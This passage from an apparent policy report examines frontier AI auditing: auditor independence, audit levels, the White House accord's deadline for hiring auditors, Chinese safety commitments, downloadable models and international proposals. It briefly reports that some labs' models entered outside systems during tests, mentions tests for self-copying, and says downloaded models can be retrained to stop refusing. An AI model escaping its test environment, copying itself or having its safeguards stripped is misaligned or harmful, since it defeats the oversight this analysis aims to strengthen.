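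Few organisations have all the skills needed to check compliance. Accountants know how to gather evidence and test a company's controls, while evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know how models misbehave. For anything beyond the simplest review, Homewood and colleagues suggest adding evaluators or other technical experts to one of the Big Four accounting firms.

Auditors' independence may be the hardest requirement to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An audit firm that specialised in frontier AI would have only a few possible clients. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before taking jobs on the other side, whether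 they are leaving an auditor or a developer. It also calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Audits also create security risks for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce this risk by logging every file the auditor opens, showing the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room, and splitting the work so that no single reviewer sees everything. These precautions cost money, and a small developer will find them harder to afford than Google will.

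An audit could make rivals trust one another more. A developer has more reason to wait if it is confident that its rivals are waiting too, and an independent finding that a rival kept its promise should be stronger evidence than the promise itself.

### Who does the checking now

*Frontier AI Auditing* surveyed outside testing in December 2025 and found that it fell well short of an audit in most respects.

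| What an auditor needs | Usual position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Access | Most testers could use only what the public could |
| Scope | Mostly the model's behaviour, rarely the company's decisions |
| Current findings | One-off tests, often with no repeat after an update |
| Independence | Testers relied on developers for access and sometimes for money |
| Freedom to publish | Confidential contracts, and some company reports did not name the testers |

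The paper proposes four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the highest anyone had reached when the paper was written, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced ones.

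It counts METR's review of an early Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. METR's later review in March 2026 showed the weakness of relying on a company's records, because Anthropic did not yet know about its January break-in.

Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In some cases, developers have let government testers see internal documents and a model's written reasoning. But the institutes mainly test models and do not certify that a company has kept to its framework. Companies also choose whether to take part.

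The White House's vetting can't reassure the public that a developer has met a common standard, because only a select group of companies would know the criteria, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that private firms should do most of the auditing under government supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and because it would be unwise to give any one institution too much power over AI. It proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to remove a bad auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in a private market for audits. The non-profit would still be valuable, because without it the planned Standards Authority would let the largest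 developers certify their own auditors.

Members of Congress have proposed both public and private checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would instead rely on independent verification organisations.

For now, the companies decide how much checking they get. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves both choices to the developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that both companies were choosing their own evaluators while calling for independent tests. The two companies have also tested each other's models, so rivals can sometimes do the checking,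 though neither would be a neutral judge of the other.

Companies can also use internal auditors, employees who check whether controls work. In large companies, they usually report to the board so that the managers they check can't silence them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that researchers have studied internal auditing much less than outside evaluations. Internal auditors can watch a company every day and see things it would never show an outsider, but they can't replace outsiders because their careers depend on the company.

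### The deadline for hiring auditors

The accord's signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. The deadline comes from a 3 December meeting with the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the SI Force formally adopted its charter in October.

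Hashim and colleagues write that the SI Force "set" the deadline, but the companies were not under orders. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that presents the dates as commitments the companies made. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
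- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Stan points out that the audit itself has no deadline, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor and that the accord has no clear penalty for lateness.

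The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to check. A company might be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work.

Avani Desai had warned about this kind of conflict a month earlier in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune (Desai, 2026). Desai welcomed the accord but complained that it does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might also agree to a narrow scope and write a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

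Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships, independent reviews of their work, and reports that state what they left out. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. That is a reason to be careful about making accreditation compulsory, but it doesn't weaken the main criticism, which is that the accord's wording would allow a company to have its controls assessed by the consultants who designed them.

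The companies could fix much of this in the minimum standards due in January. They could bar auditors from checking controls they helped to design, and require each auditor to publish the scope and main findings of its audit. Anthropic's policy already excludes outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the other signatories could copy some of its wording.

### Which developers count

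Amazon and Microsoft, both large American developers, did not sign the accord, so they have no deadline for hiring an auditor.

A wider standard would need a rule for which companies it covers. California's law covers companies based on how much computing they used to build a model, so a company that builds an equally capable model with less computing could fall outside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes covering any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the best Chinese models would generally be covered.

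### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), they promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen assessments of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

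These pledges resemble the White House commitments of 2023. They call for testing, but the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote do not specify which test results would stop a release.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. Models that approach a yellow line need stronger protection and more oversight, and those that cross a red line may face limits on further development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, including a danger for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. It also recommends predicting a model's abilities before training begins.

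But the laboratory and Concordia wrote the document as an example for developers, and no company has to adopt it. By the middle of 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published frameworks. They may still test for severe risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking skills and the ability to copy themselves, but it did not publish the results. Outside China, France's Mistral also has no framework.

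Chinese companies also face government rules that American ones do not. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A recommended national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk and includes numerical thresholds. China has therefore gone further than the United States towards common tests, the second degree of harmonisation. But the tests mostly concern matters such as discrimination, reliability and political content, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a weapon.

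Chinese officials take the larger dangers seriously. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidance refers to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on this by requiring every frontier developer to maintain a safety framework. They see "emerging global convergence" around such frameworks. Governments are converging on the problems they describe, but there is much less convergence in what the leading Chinese companies publish.

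### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers and some American ones publish their models' weights for download. This is a problem for the existing frameworks because most safeguards against misuse work on the developer's own servers, where the developer screens requests, bans abusive accounts, and repairs a filter when someone finds a way around it.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave out the filters, retrain the model until it stops refusing, and pass the altered version on to others. The developer cannot see this, and security against theft doesn't help because the developer has already published the weights.

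The difference between hosted and downloadable models is greatest when testers discover a danger after release. Suppose they find, a month after release, that a model can help people make a known biological weapon. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can start blocking those requests that day. If 100,000 people have already downloaded the model, the company can remove it from its website, but their copies will still work.

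A common standard would therefore have to rely more on checks before release. Testers would need to try retraining a model to remove its safeguards, as a criminal would, and leave a safety margin in case people later build better tools. Developers could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which seems to hold up better than removing the knowledge after training. Outside checks are practical at this stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a downloadable model, in connection with its release.

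If these measures are not enough, the developer has to keep the weights private. Under the same threshold, a developer that sells access through its own servers might then only have to add filters, while one that built its business on free downloads might have to cancel a release. Developers of downloadable models therefore have good reason to resist a standard written by companies with private models.

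One compromise would place some duties on the cloud companies that run downloaded models for business customers. They could screen requests as OpenAI does. This would reduce casual misuse, but a determined attacker could still run the model on a private computer.

Downloadable models are easier to test. An institute in London can test a Chinese model without its developer's permission and repeat the test whenever methods improve. The institute still would not see the developer's training records or learn how the company decided to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* mostly leaves out downloadable models because only part of its scheme applies to them.

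### International proposals

On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reported. Such oversight falls under common enforcement, the fourth degree of harmonisation. But an international overseer would need common thresholds to enforce, and the leading companies still disagree about where to set them.

A day later, according to Stan, Sam Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and global standards. OpenAI has also asked the American government to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Such standards would require a common threshold for automated AI research, on which OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree.

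Britain has proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact, which it will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

The part on disclosure could do the most good in the near term. If governments agreed on a definition of a serious incident, which could be broader than California's, they could compare reports from different countries. Agreement on independent checks might let a developer use one audit in several countries. None of the four topics covers capability thresholds or required responses, so companies could still set these differently.

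The compact's main attraction is that both China and the United States belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so the least willing government can block an agreement, just as the least willing company can block an industry pledge. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so a slow negotiation could also delay British law.

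### Whether an American standard is worth having without China

The value of a standard that covers only American companies depends on the danger it is meant to prevent.

An American standard would help most with accidents, because each developer adds its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six American and four Chinese developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident a year. The expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. If the standard halves the risk at the American companies, that number falls to 0.14, even if the Chinese companies change nothing. The risk at each Chinese company would have to rise from 2% to 3.5% to cancel the benefit. An American standard would also cover Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models entered outside systems during tests in 2026.

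Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model nine months after the American ones appear, American filters will have delayed attackers by nine months. Software companies could use that time to find and fix the flaws the new models can exploit. Preparing defenses against a biological attack would probably take longer.

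An American standard would be least effective at slowing a race to automate AI research. American companies could lose their lead during a long halt, and Chinese developers would have no duty to stop when they caught up.

*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a similar view of partial participation in audits. Auditors who work with only a few companies can still find problems and spread good methods. But careful developers then take on burdens that others avoid, while the public remains exposed to risks from the companies with the weakest protections.

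An American standard could therefore begin with measures that help even if nobody else adopts them, such as incident reports, outside audits and better isolation of models during tests. The companies could make longer and more expensive delays depend on China accepting similar ones. Chinese developers would find it easier to join later if the standard used published tests that they could run themselves.
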